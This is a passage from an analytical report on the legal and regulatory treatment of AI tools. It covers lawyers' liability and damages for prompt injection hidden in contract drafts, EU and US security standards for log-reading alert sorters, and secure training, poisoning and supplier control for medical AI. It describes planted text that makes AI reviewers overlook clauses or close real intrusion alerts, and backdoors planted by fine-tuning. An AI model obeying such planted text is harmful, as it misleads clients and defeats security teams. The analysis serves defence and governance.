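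According to Sagin, the Parauapebas court held that the wrong was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any AI read it. Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers, but the judge fined them directly, reasoning that anyone who sabotages the court's systems loses the protection meant for legitimate advocacy. The worker they represented won part of the claim.

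Conduct rules deal with concealment much better than with manipulation, so a visible instruction is harder to judge. The draft might, for example, ask AI reviewers in ordinary type to note that the indemnity is standard. Spader wrote that Elliott could have addressed AI systems in words everyone could see and answer. By that reasoning, the visible sentence may be no worse than a salesperson's exaggeration, although it could mislead the tool as effectively as a hidden one.

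The professional rules also bind only lawyers. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* points out that a business competitor could put hidden instructions in a demand letter without breaching any of them. Other duties may still apply. For example, everyone who submits a paper to the US patent office certifies that its statements are true to their knowledge, and Bush and Gray warn that hidden text meant to steer an examiner's tools could make a patent unenforceable.

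### Is the deceived lawyer at fault?

An attack on an AI tool probably doesn't excuse a lawyer who misses an indemnity in a single contract. If the clause was on the page in normal type, the lawyer could have read it without the tool. California expects lawyers to review all AI outputs, and Alabama advises checking AI factual summaries against the source documents.

The answer could change with the number of documents. Suppose a client is buying a company and its law firm has to review 2,000 supplier contracts in a week. The client may not pay enough for the firm to read them all, so the firm tests the tool on 100 contracts, screens the rest for hidden text and reads the most valuable ones. If an instruction in visible prose gets past these checks, the firm has a decent case that it took reasonable care. If it did no screening, an opponent can point to the five-second check it skipped.

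Discipline is separate from compensation, so a bar may decide that one careless review does not deserve punishment even if a civil court orders the firm to pay for it.

### What the client can recover

The easiest party for the client to sue is usually its own law firm, which is known, solvent and often insured. The client has to show that the firm was careless and that better advice would have changed the outcome. If the client would have signed anyway, because it badly needed the deal and the other side would not change the terms, it recovers nothing for the indemnity.

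English courts deal with this uncertainty by valuing the lost chance. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors had failed to warn a buyer about liabilities in an acquisition, and the Court of Appeal allowed the buyer to claim for the chance of negotiating better terms. If *p* is that chance, then roughly

$$\text{damages} = p \times (\text{amount paid} - \text{amount due on the better terms})$$

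Suppose the client has paid £5 million and had a 60% chance of negotiating a £1 million cap. Its damages would be about £2.4 million, which is 60% of the £4 million difference. Many American courts instead ask whether the better result was more likely than not, so the client would recover the whole £4 million at 60% and nothing at 40%. The delay in the example also creates a risk that the time limit for suing will run out before the client has to pay.

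The client can also bring a fraud claim against whoever planted the text. One obstacle is that a machine, not a person, received the false message. An English court accepted in *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007) that somebody can deceive a company through a machine acting for it, though that case concerned a much simpler system than a language model. Another obstacle is that the clause was visible. American courts generally require the victim's reliance to be justifiable, and often hold people to contracts they could have read. English law is more favourable to the victim, because carelessness is no defence to deceit.

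A claim against the toolmaker looks harder. The law firm bought the tool, so the client usually has no contract with the maker, and the firm's own contract may cap what the maker owes. A specific promise, such as that the tool ignores hidden text, would help the firm more than a general assurance about security.

All of these claims depend on the original file. Converting a PDF into flat images can remove invisible text before the model reads it, but it also removes the proof. Sagin advises lawyers who suspect manipulation to keep the file exactly as it arrived and ask the court for an expert examination. If a firm flattened every incoming draft and deleted the originals, its client would be unable to show who had attempted the deception.

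## Security standards and product law for tools used in cybersecurity

A security tool can do its job badly, for instance by ranking a break-in as harmless, or it can have weaknesses of its own, such as a login page that lets an intruder read every log the company keeps. EU product law deals mainly with such weaknesses. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a tool that sorts security alerts to be secure, but it does not set a minimum for how many break-ins the tool must catch.

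Prompt injection makes a tool's security flaws hard to separate from its detection errors. If an intruder plants a line in a log that leads an alert-sorting tool to close an alert, the intruder has exploited a weakness in the tool, but the company sees only a missed break-in. A buyer who tested the tool only on ordinary logs would not find the weakness, and neither would an assessor who checked only passwords and encryption.

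The sorter has to process text from attackers, because outsiders choose much of what a log contains, including file names, web addresses and the usernames in failed logins. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw called Log4Shell by entering text that a widely used logging library treated as a command. Developers fixed that flaw by changing the library's code, but nobody knows how to make a similar repair to a language model.

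### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires the maker of a product to assess its cybersecurity risks and then meet the essential requirements in Annex I. Part I of the annex, reproduced in *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and lists specific properties. None of them mentions AI, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

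| Requirement | What it could mean for the alert sorter |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities | The maker fixes weaknesses that it knows an intruder could realistically use |
| Secure default settings | The sorter can rank alerts but cannot close them until the customer turns that on |
| Limited attack surface | The model receives only the log fields it needs |
| Protection against unauthorised manipulation | Outsiders cannot change the sorter's instructions, settings or stored data |
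| Reduced impact of incidents | A manipulated model cannot delete alerts or alter the original logs |
| Recording of relevant activity | The sorter keeps the text the model received and the decision it made |
| Security updates | Updates install automatically by default, and the customer can opt out |

Limiting the attack surface is harder for the sorter than for most software. A router's maker can switch off a remote login that few customers use, but the sorter would be much less useful without access to the subject lines of suspicious emails. The sorter's maker could still pass on numbers and fixed codes where they are enough, and keep free text away from the part of the system that makes the decision.

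The requirement on manipulation covers data, commands, programs and configuration, so it clearly applies to an intruder who edits the sorter's system prompt. It is less clear whether it applies to an intruder who writes a false line in a log, because this changes none of the sorter's files and the log accurately records what the intruder wrote. The maker could argue that nothing was manipulated, but the customer could reasonably reply that the planted line works as a command.

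Part II of the annex requires makers to test their products regularly after the sale, fix vulnerabilities without delay and generally provide security updates free of charge. These duties normally last at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Companies often retire hosted language models sooner, so the sorter's maker may have to change models during the support period and repeat its attack tests each time. Breaches of the essential requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

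### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. According to *Security by Design*, a guide to the act from the chip maker Microchip, this excludes weaknesses exploitable only in a laboratory or test mode. The act does not define "known".

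On a broad reading, susceptibility to prompt injection qualifies. The word "susceptibility" fits it exactly, and attackers have already put instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails, which the sorter reads. The weakness is also well documented. OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software flaws, puts prompt injection first in its list of the main risks of language-model applications, and its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* maps 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to 25 security frameworks. One of the act's recitals also calls data poisoning and adversarial attacks "AI specific vulnerabilities".

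On this reading, if no maker can remove the weakness, no maker could legally sell an installed language-model tool that reads text from strangers. That would be an awkward result, because EU lawmakers could have banned such tools openly and didn't. The requirement applies only "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", but it would be odd for a maker to escape it by declaring it inapplicable to a serious, known weakness.

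On the narrow reading, a vulnerability becomes known when somebody identifies a particular flaw in a particular product. An example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which received its own entry, CVE-2025-32711, in the international list of software vulnerabilities and which Microsoft fixed. The general tendency of models to follow planted text would then be a risk that the maker has to reduce under the other requirements, much as companies manage the risk that somebody will guess a password. NIST (2026) gives this approach some support. In June it announced a mathematical proof, based on the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

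The narrow reading could favour makers that never attack their own sorters, since they would know of no particular flaw. The duties to assess risks and run regular tests limit this advantage, and outsiders also find flaws. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that NIST wants to modernise its National Vulnerability Database to accommodate AI-powered vulnerability research. If AI finds more flaws, makers will have more known vulnerabilities to deal with.

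The narrow reading is more workable, as long as "a particular flaw" includes an attack method that works repeatedly. If a tester shows that log lines written like a maintenance notice often make the sorter close real alerts, the maker knows of an exploitable vulnerability. This is true even if the maker can block only some wordings and would have to remove the sorter's power to close alerts to stop the rest. A low success rate isn't necessarily a defence. If each planted line has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an intruder who plants 50 lines has a 64% chance of at least one success.

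### Outside assessment, dates and the link to the AI Act

Makers of most products can check compliance themselves. If the sorter is in the lower class of "important" products, its maker can do so only by fully applying a harmonised standard, a common specification from the European Commission or a suitable European certification scheme that covers the requirements. If the sorter is in the higher class, its maker needs an outside assessment or a certificate even if it follows a harmonised standard.

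An outside assessor may not try prompt injection. The assessment covers the risks the product poses, so whether it includes prompt injection depends largely on whether the maker treated the contents of logs as hostile in its risk assessment. A standard for security products that predates language models could let a maker assess its own sorter without considering those models.

The act entered into force on December 10, 2024. Its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies from September 11, 2026, and its product requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Products placed on the market before that date have to meet these requirements only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. Replacing the sorter's model could count as such a modification if it affects the product's security or changes its intended purpose.

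Article 12 links the act to the AI Act. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if three conditions hold:

1. The product meets the requirements in Part I of Annex I.
2. The maker's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet those in Part II.
3. The maker's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act shows that the product reaches the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

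Under the third condition, a maker whose declaration covered encryption and updates but not deceptive inputs would not have shown compliance with Article 15. According to the recital that mentions AI-specific vulnerabilities, makers of high-risk systems should include those vulnerabilities in the risk assessment.

The link could help a company that sells installed research software to judges. That company has to meet Article 15 from December 2, 2027, nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply. The link doesn't help the maker of an ordinary alert sorter, because such a tool is usually not high-risk.

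### What NIS2 asks of the organisations using these tools

The NIS2 Directive generally covers medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including energy, water, health and digital infrastructure. It therefore covers a sizeable hospital or water company that uses the alert sorter, but not most law firms. Because NIS2 is a directive, the duties come from each member state's national law. The states had until October 17, 2024 to pass those laws, and many missed the deadline.

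Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to an organisation's networks and information systems. The minimum measures include handling incidents, securing the supply chain, buying and maintaining systems securely, and checking whether the measures work. Organisations must also consider vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier. Management must approve and oversee the measures, so a board can't leave security entirely to the company that sold the sorter.

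If a water company's sorter closes an alert about an intruder, a regulator could ask whether the company knew the sorter read attackers' text, whether it had tested the sorter on hostile logs, and whether anyone ever looked at closed alerts. NIS2 does not make the company liable for every break-in, but a company with no answers to these questions would struggle to show that it had met its duty to check that its security measures work. For "essential" organisations, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

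A 2024 implementing regulation sets more detailed rules for some digital companies, including cloud providers and managed security providers, which run security for clients. It requires them to automate monitoring where feasible and to minimize false alarms and missed events. A provider that measured only the errors the sorter makes when no one is trying to fool it would leave out the missed events that intruders cause on purpose.

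NIS2 also affects suppliers that it does not directly cover. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) advises security companies to prepare for NIS2 even if they only serve covered organisations under contract, since those customers will pass its requirements on to them.

### What the American standards tell a developer to do

NIST has three projects on AI security, but none has produced a finished document specifying which controls the sorter's maker should use. The projects' names changed this autumn because an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The new name does not limit the documents to exceptionally capable systems.

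Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks is the furthest along. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) records its 2025 edition as final, and a draft of the next edition is open for comment until December 18, 2026. NIST (2026) describes the new draft as focused on attacks on agents and corresponding mitigations, and the draft adds a separate index of those attacks. A developer can use the taxonomy as a checklist when deciding which attacks to plan for. The index may also help customers name particular attacks in a contract, instead of asking for protection against "adversarial AI" in general. The taxonomy doesn't set a maximum attack success rate for products.

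The second project adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to plan their security. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, propose three focus areas:

- *Secure* covers protecting AI systems themselves.
- *Defend* covers using AI to improve an organisation's defences, and the difficulties of doing so.
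- *Thwart* covers resisting attackers who use AI.

The alert sorter belongs under both Secure and Defend, and a good result under one is little evidence of a good result under the other. The draft gives each security outcome in the framework a priority for each focus area, where 1 means high priority, 2 moderate and 3 foundational (NIST, 2026). Organisations can adjust the priorities to their own risks and resources.

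The Profile was a preliminary draft when NIST published it in December 2025, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still gives its status as "Reviewing Comments". A NIST report on a January workshop lists the Profile's stability over time among the themes participants raised. The Profile is difficult to write into a multi-year contract because its recommended practices may change before the contract ends.

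The control overlays would be the most practical of the three for a developer. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, such as restricting access and keeping logs. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI. The agency originally aimed to issue the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The project page, last updated on October 20, 2026, offers only a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued in January. The sorter's maker would need the overlay for assistants or for agents.

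### ETSI's standard, the UK code and advice on agents

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 is finished, unlike the American overlays. It began as the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification and then, in December 2025, into a European Standard. The code and the standard each have 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal.

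The security standards tell developers to consider attacks such as data poisoning when assessing threats, and to design systems that can withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. Developers should give a system only the permissions it needs, document its data, models and prompts, and test its security before release, preferably with independent testers. After a major update, they should test it again as if it were a new version. The organisations that run the system also have duties, including logging and monitoring its behaviour.

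This is a sensible programme for the sorter's maker, who would plant hostile text in logs before release, restrict what the sorter can close, and repeat the tests when the model changes. However, the standard sets no pass mark, so two makers could both follow it and sell sorters with very different resistance to attack. It also isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

National cyber agencies have also published advice on agents, which is relevant if the sorter can act on what it finds. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends limiting a tool's privileges when it reads untrusted text. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. The practices include monitoring agents, keeping evidence and shutting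 down unwanted activity, but they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document's definition of a control incident also excludes actions that an adversary directed. It would therefore exclude a case in which the sorter followed an intruder's instruction to close an alert, although the sorter's operator could still use the advice on keeping evidence.

### How voluntary standards become binding

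None of these documents binds a private toolmaker by itself. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like. Customers can make a standard binding by requiring it as a condition of purchase.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | How it could bind a toolmaker |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | 2025 edition final; new edition in draft | A contract lists attacks from it that the maker must test for |
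| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, under revision | A customer requires selected outcomes |
| AI control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | Federal agencies adopt them and pass them on to suppliers |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published European Standard | A tender or contract requires it |
| UK code of practice | Published, voluntary | A tender or contract requires it |
| US practices for agent incidents | Published, voluntary | A contract requires particular practices |

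The overlays have the clearest route to becoming mandatory, because US federal agencies must already apply controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue to their own systems. Defence contracts can also make NIST standards binding on private companies. Microsoft's *Securing AI in the Defense Industrial Base* notes that contractors must meet NIST SP 800-171, a set of rules for protecting sensitive government information, and CMMC, the Pentagon's programme for checking that they do. Defence contractors can lose business if they fail to meet SP 800-171, though it is only guidance for most companies.

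SP 800-171 requires contractors to monitor their systems for attacks. A contractor that relied on the sorter for this would have to convince an assessor that the monitoring works. The requirement does not mention a test with hostile logs, but an assessor who knew about prompt injection could reasonably ask for one.

Contracts can also lower the standard of security. Ludvigsen points out that the parties can agree to less than best practice where no statute prevents it. If a small company buys a browser-based sorter on the seller's standard terms, the seller may promise very little security. If a contract requires state-of-the-art security and the product falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the customer can sue for breach of contract while the authorities enforce the act.

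### Should a language model do this work at all?

Ludvigsen, a legal scholar at Durham, argues that language models fit security work so poorly that they cannot meet the legal requirements for it. The argument starts from five norms of security engineering: developers should not rely on secrecy, should follow best practice, should ideally use state-of-the-art defences, should understand every component of the system, and should keep the system available when needed. Language models give irregular and sometimes false answers, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data or structure of most models. Because EU security law largely follows the same norms and requires precision, Ludvigsen concludes that tools built on these models cannot comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 or the AI Act.

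Ludvigsen prefers symbolic AI, which follows human-written rules and therefore behaves predictably. An attacker can't stop a fixed rule from raising an alert by planting a sentence about maintenance in a log. If a company uses a language model anyway, Ludvigsen recommends having other systems supervise it.

The norm about understanding every component is the hardest for the sorter to meet. After a break-in, investigators need to know why the sorter closed an alert. If a fixed rule closed it, they can read the rule, but a model's stated reason may be wrong, as the surgical video experiments showed. Keeping the exact input helps investigators repeat the decision, but doesn't fully explain it.

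The point about secrecy is weaker. Ludvigsen relies on Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. A model can be closed without breaking this principle. A sorter would break it if its safety depended on keeping its system prompt secret from intruders, but its maker can avoid that by restricting what the model can do.

Ludvigsen also considers error rates above a couple of percent unacceptable in systems that handle thousands of queries per second. This is persuasive for a tool that blocks traffic automatically, because a 1% error rate at 1,000 decisions per second produces 864,000 errors a day. It is less persuasive for a tool that ranks alerts for people to read, because a slightly wrong order may do no harm.

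Ludvigsen's legal conclusion goes too far. The paper contrasts the AI Act's "appropriate" cybersecurity with a stricter state-of-the-art duty in the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2. But the Cyber Resilience Act also requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks, and NIS2 requires organisations to consider both the state of the art and the cost. None of these laws requires a security tool to be right every time. The paper also describes the use of language models in deployed security as only theoretical, although Microsoft had been selling Security Copilot since 2024.

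The case for using language models in defence starts with security teams receiving more alerts than they can read. Many of the clues are in emails, scripts and notes that fixed rules handle badly, and those rules catch only what their writers anticipated. NIST's work reflects this interest. The Profile has a Defend area, and *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) reports on a draft guide to using AI for analysis under the Cybersecurity Framework. That guide is weaker support for the sorter, because a model analysing a company's own security plans is exposed to much less hostile text than one reading an intruder's logs.

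A simple comparison shows what a buyer would need to measure. Let *r* be the share of real break-ins that a rule-based system puts among the alerts the team has time to read, *m* the share a language model puts there when nobody manipulates it, and *a* the chance that an intruder's planted text hides an alert the model would otherwise have put there. The model does better if

$$m(1-a) > r$$

With invented figures of 60% for the rules and 90% for the model, the model does better than the rules until planted text works a third of the time, so even a vulnerable sorter could be worth having. But *a*, the rate at which planted text works, can rise for the same product as intruders refine their wording, and wording that works could hide every alert from the same break-in.

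A company can combine fixed rules with a language model by letting the rules set a minimum priority for each alert and allowing the model to raise that priority but never lower it. An intruder's note about planned maintenance then can't push an alert below the priority the rules set. The intruder could still try to make the model raise the priority of hundreds of harmless alerts, so the team should reserve part of its reading time for the alerts that the rules ranked highest.

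## Secure training and control over model suppliers

Fixed rules and limited permissions protect a company when an attacker fools its model. Secure training addresses tampering that happens before the toolmaker uses the model, which those protections do not reveal. This is difficult for the law because the toolmaker usually has to answer for the product, while another company did most of the training.

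### What secure training involves

Secure training means protecting a model from deliberate corruption while developers build it and change it.

Secure training starts with provenance, a record of where the data came from, when the developer collected it and who could have edited it. Provenance matters for web data because some datasets are lists of web addresses instead of stored copies of the pages. If the domain in a listed address expires, an attacker can buy it and put false text there before the next developer downloads the page.

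Developers then have to guard the stored data. They can restrict who may edit it and use cryptographic hashes to reveal later changes. Hashes cannot detect data that was already false when it was stored, such as the vaccine articles in Alber and colleagues' poisoning experiment.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, can plant a backdoor, and even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. A toolmaker should therefore repeat its attack tests on the fine-tuned model and not rely on results for the original. These tests will probably miss a well-made backdoor, because the tester may not know the trigger. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of a trillion sequences.

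Finally, developers need to control later changes by giving each version a number, testing it before release and keeping the old one available.

European law partly covers training data and model suppliers. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that involve training to document how they collected their data and where it came from. If a provider does no training, Article 10 applies only to its test data, so a company that only writes prompts for a hosted model can argue that its duty doesn't cover the model's original training data. That argument is weaker under Article 15, whose measures against poisoning extend to pre-trained components. In the US, the FDA asks device makers, in non-binding draft guidance from 2025, to describe how they collected, cleaned, labelled and stored their data.

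### What a toolmaker can check

The hospital assistant depends on the foundation model's training data, the letters the assistant's maker used for fine-tuning, and the hospital's own reference documents. The maker can read a sample of the letters, and the hospital can control its reference documents, but neither the maker nor the hospital can inspect the trillions of words in the foundation model's training data. Hall Render notes that device makers may also lack information about a supplier's architecture, evaluation methods and updates.

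The maker could instead download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. It could check that the file matches the official release and run the model on its own servers, so the model would change only when the maker decided to change it. The maker often still couldn't check what the model was trained on, because many developers publish the weights without the training data. It would also be responsible for replacing the model when one more resistant to attacks appears.

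### What EU law requires of model companies

The AI Act's duties for companies that supply general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026.

Article 53 requires two sets of documents. The first is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can ask to see it. The second is for downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. This second set must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and, where applicable, the type and provenance of its training data. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that free open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless they are models with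 systemic risk.

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities are powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives providers of these models extra duties, including evaluating them by state-of-the-art methods and conducting and documenting adversarial testing. *Recital 114* (European Commission) adds that providers should test in particular before first putting a model on the market, using their own staff or independent testers as appropriate.

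Article 55 contains the AI Act's most explicit demand for adversarial testing, which providers must carry out "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A company could therefore test thoroughly whether its model helps with biological weapons and never test whether it follows an instruction hidden in a referral letter. If such an instruction made the model omit a penicillin allergy, the risk to that patient would be grave, but it would hardly be systemic unless the same weakness affected hospitals across Europe.

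The toolmaker may not see the results either. The Act requires a description of adversarial testing in the documents for the authorities, but not in those for downstream providers. A toolmaker therefore has a right to learn about the model's limitations in general, but no clear right to the attack results that would help it most.

Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to a recital, this can involve securing the weights, servers and datasets, so the requirement supports controls against poisoning as well as theft. The duty applies whether the company sells the model alone or inside a product.

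### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how model companies can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, but under *Article 55* a provider of a systemic-risk model must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying if it follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard. Most leading model companies signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

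The transparency chapter is more useful to toolmakers. Signatories promise to answer a downstream provider's request for necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The maker of the hospital assistant could use this promise to ask how the model behaves when a retrieved document contains instructions. The supplier could still withhold details to protect trade secrets.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It concentrates on a few large dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Its security measures mainly protect model weights from theft, but they also include checking training data for tampering. A signatory can meet these commitments without certifying that its model is suitable for a hospital.

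Fine-tuning rarely moves these duties to the toolmaker. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A toolmaker that fine-tunes on a few thousand letters uses a tiny fraction of that, but it is still responsible for the finished tool if the tool is high-risk.

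### When suppliers have to help

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

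The maker of a high-risk hospital assistant could therefore ask for attack test results, notice of changes and a test copy of the model. Article 25 does not list these, and a recital protects the supplier's trade secrets and intellectual property, so the companies would have to negotiate. A small developer has little bargaining power against a model company with millions of customers. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, which would help if large suppliers accepted them.

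Article 25 follows the same delayed timetable as Article 15. It does not help the makers of the contract reviewer or the ordinary alert sorter, since neither tool is usually high-risk. These makers can rely on Article 53 but have no statutory right to a supplier's help with testing.

### What a software bill of materials leaves out

In the US, section 524B requires makers of internet-connected devices to provide a software bill of materials, which lists each device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. In its guidance, FDA asks for details such as each component's supplier, name and version, how long the supplier will support it, and any known vulnerabilities. When researchers find a flaw in a common library, the maker can search the list and identify the affected devices within minutes. After the Log4Shell flaw became public, many companies did not know which of their products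 contained the affected library.

For the hospital assistant, the list would include the database software and the library that sends text to the hosted model. It might also include the model's name and version number, but these do not show what data the model was trained on, who fine-tuned it or whether it contains a backdoor. A poisoned model also has no faulty line of code for a scanner to match against known flaws.

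Two widely used formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now describe models and datasets. A toolmaker could use them to record the sources of its fine-tuning data and a hash of the resulting weights. The toolmaker could not list the foundation model's training data unless the supplier disclosed it, and section 524B does not require the supplier to do so.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires a software bill of materials, which must cover at least a product's main components and has the same limitation. The Act also requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate components from others. For an installed alert sorter, this could reasonably include attacking the model before choosing it.

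### A master file for foundation models

To work around the supplier's secrecy, FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests that a model company could voluntarily put confidential information into a Foundation Model Device Master File. Device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the company's permission, and FDA's reviewers could read it. Innolitics reports that FDA had already suggested a master file during a 2024 consultation about a model inside another company's device. Chen, Leiser and Dworkin (2025), in *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models*, examined a similar arrangement for drug development.

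According to Hall Render, the file could include:

- the model's architecture and the provenance of its training data;
- supported uses, known limitations and ways in which the model fails;
- results on healthcare benchmarks, including for subgroups of patients;
- safety guardrails, commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs.

This would give FDA much of what a software bill of materials leaves out. It does not explicitly name attack test results, though they could fit under guardrails or known failures. A future version should list them separately, because a company could describe its guardrails at length without revealing how often people get past them.

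The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The maker might not see the file, because the arrangement is meant to keep it confidential. FDA could then know about a weakness that the maker needed to test for, without the maker knowing. With existing master files, FDA sends its detailed questions to the file's owner and tells the applicant only that a problem exists.

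MedTech Dive quotes the lawyer Brigid Bondoc comparing the idea to master files for drugs, which let the manufacturer of a gel capsule tell FDA what is in it without telling the drug company that uses it. The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but a foundation model company has less reason to file than a capsule maker, which depends on drug companies for its sales. Device makers are only a small part of the foundation model company's market. A capsule's recipe also changes much less often than a hosted model does.

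FDA acknowledges that model companies have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks suppliers could compete for medical customers by publishing more of this information. That could work for a company that wants to specialise in healthcare, but a general supplier may decide that a few more customers are not worth the paperwork and the promises about updates. FDA could strengthen the incentive by asking device makers, under section 524B, for security information that only suppliers have. Device makers would then have a reason to prefer suppliers with a file, but some might have to give up the best available model because its developer refused to take part.

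### Who should control updates

A supplier's update can change a device without its maker doing anything. Lenz points out that under the US quality-system rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change. FDA asks in its paper how makers should detect suppliers' updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for handling changes range from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

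The FDA already lets device makers arrange some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the maker describes and tests for the changes up front, and must then carry them out exactly as planned. A maker could use such a plan to switch models after a specified set of attack tests, but could not easily use it to cover a supplier's update that it learned about only afterward.

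The quality-system rules have a more useful but less discussed provision on suppliers. ISO 13485, which now binds US device makers, requires them to evaluate their suppliers. Where applicable, they also need a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether its product meets the buyer's requirements. A maker that builds a medical device on a hosted model without such an agreement should therefore be able to explain why, even without a new FDA policy on AI.

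This gives some support to the device industry's position. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that, in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, industry groups urged FDA to rely on its quality-system rules. Their trade association AdvaMed had similarly argued that FDA's powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*. AdvaMed is right that the rules already cover suppliers, but those rules work best when the buyer can insist on its terms or choose another supplier.

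FDA received more than 500 comments on the 2026 paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of both device makers and model companies. The Chamber wants FDA to judge performance in a defined use instead of general "competency", and to keep requirements proportionate to risk. Testing for attacks in the defined use is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to the device maker. Vaidya reported that provider groups want developers to be responsible, but "developer" could mean the device maker, the model company or both.

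Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that "that's not always happening". She thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. This division of responsibility is fair as long as vendors tell hospitals when a tool has changed.

### What buyers can secure

Hospitals, law firms and security teams buy AI tools from toolmakers and seldom deal with the model company. Certificates are the easiest evidence to ask for. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies that an organisation has a management system for AI, and a SOC 2 report gives an outside accountant's findings on an organisation's security controls. Either can help a buyer reject a careless supplier, but neither establishes that a model's training data is clean or that the model resists prompt injection. Buyers should also check whose work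 a certificate covers, because a toolmaker's certificate may not cover the company that hosts the model.

Contracts can be more specific. Hall Render advises companies to review their terms on versions, update notices, audit rights, incident response and contingency plans, among other things.

A fixed version is probably the most useful of these for preventing surprises. Model companies often offer one name that always points to the newest version and another, usually with a date, that points to the same version until they retire it. A toolmaker that uses the dated name avoids most sudden changes, although the supplier may still alter the filters around the model. But an older version may be easier to attack. A customer that stayed on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 instead of moving to Opus 5, for example, would have kept the model that attackers fooled more often.

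Notice of changes gives the buyer time to test. Thirty days would be enough for many tools, but the contract should allow faster security fixes so that a supplier doesn't have to leave a serious weakness open for a month. The toolmaker can give only as much notice as it gets from the model company, so a hospital should ask what notice that company has promised.

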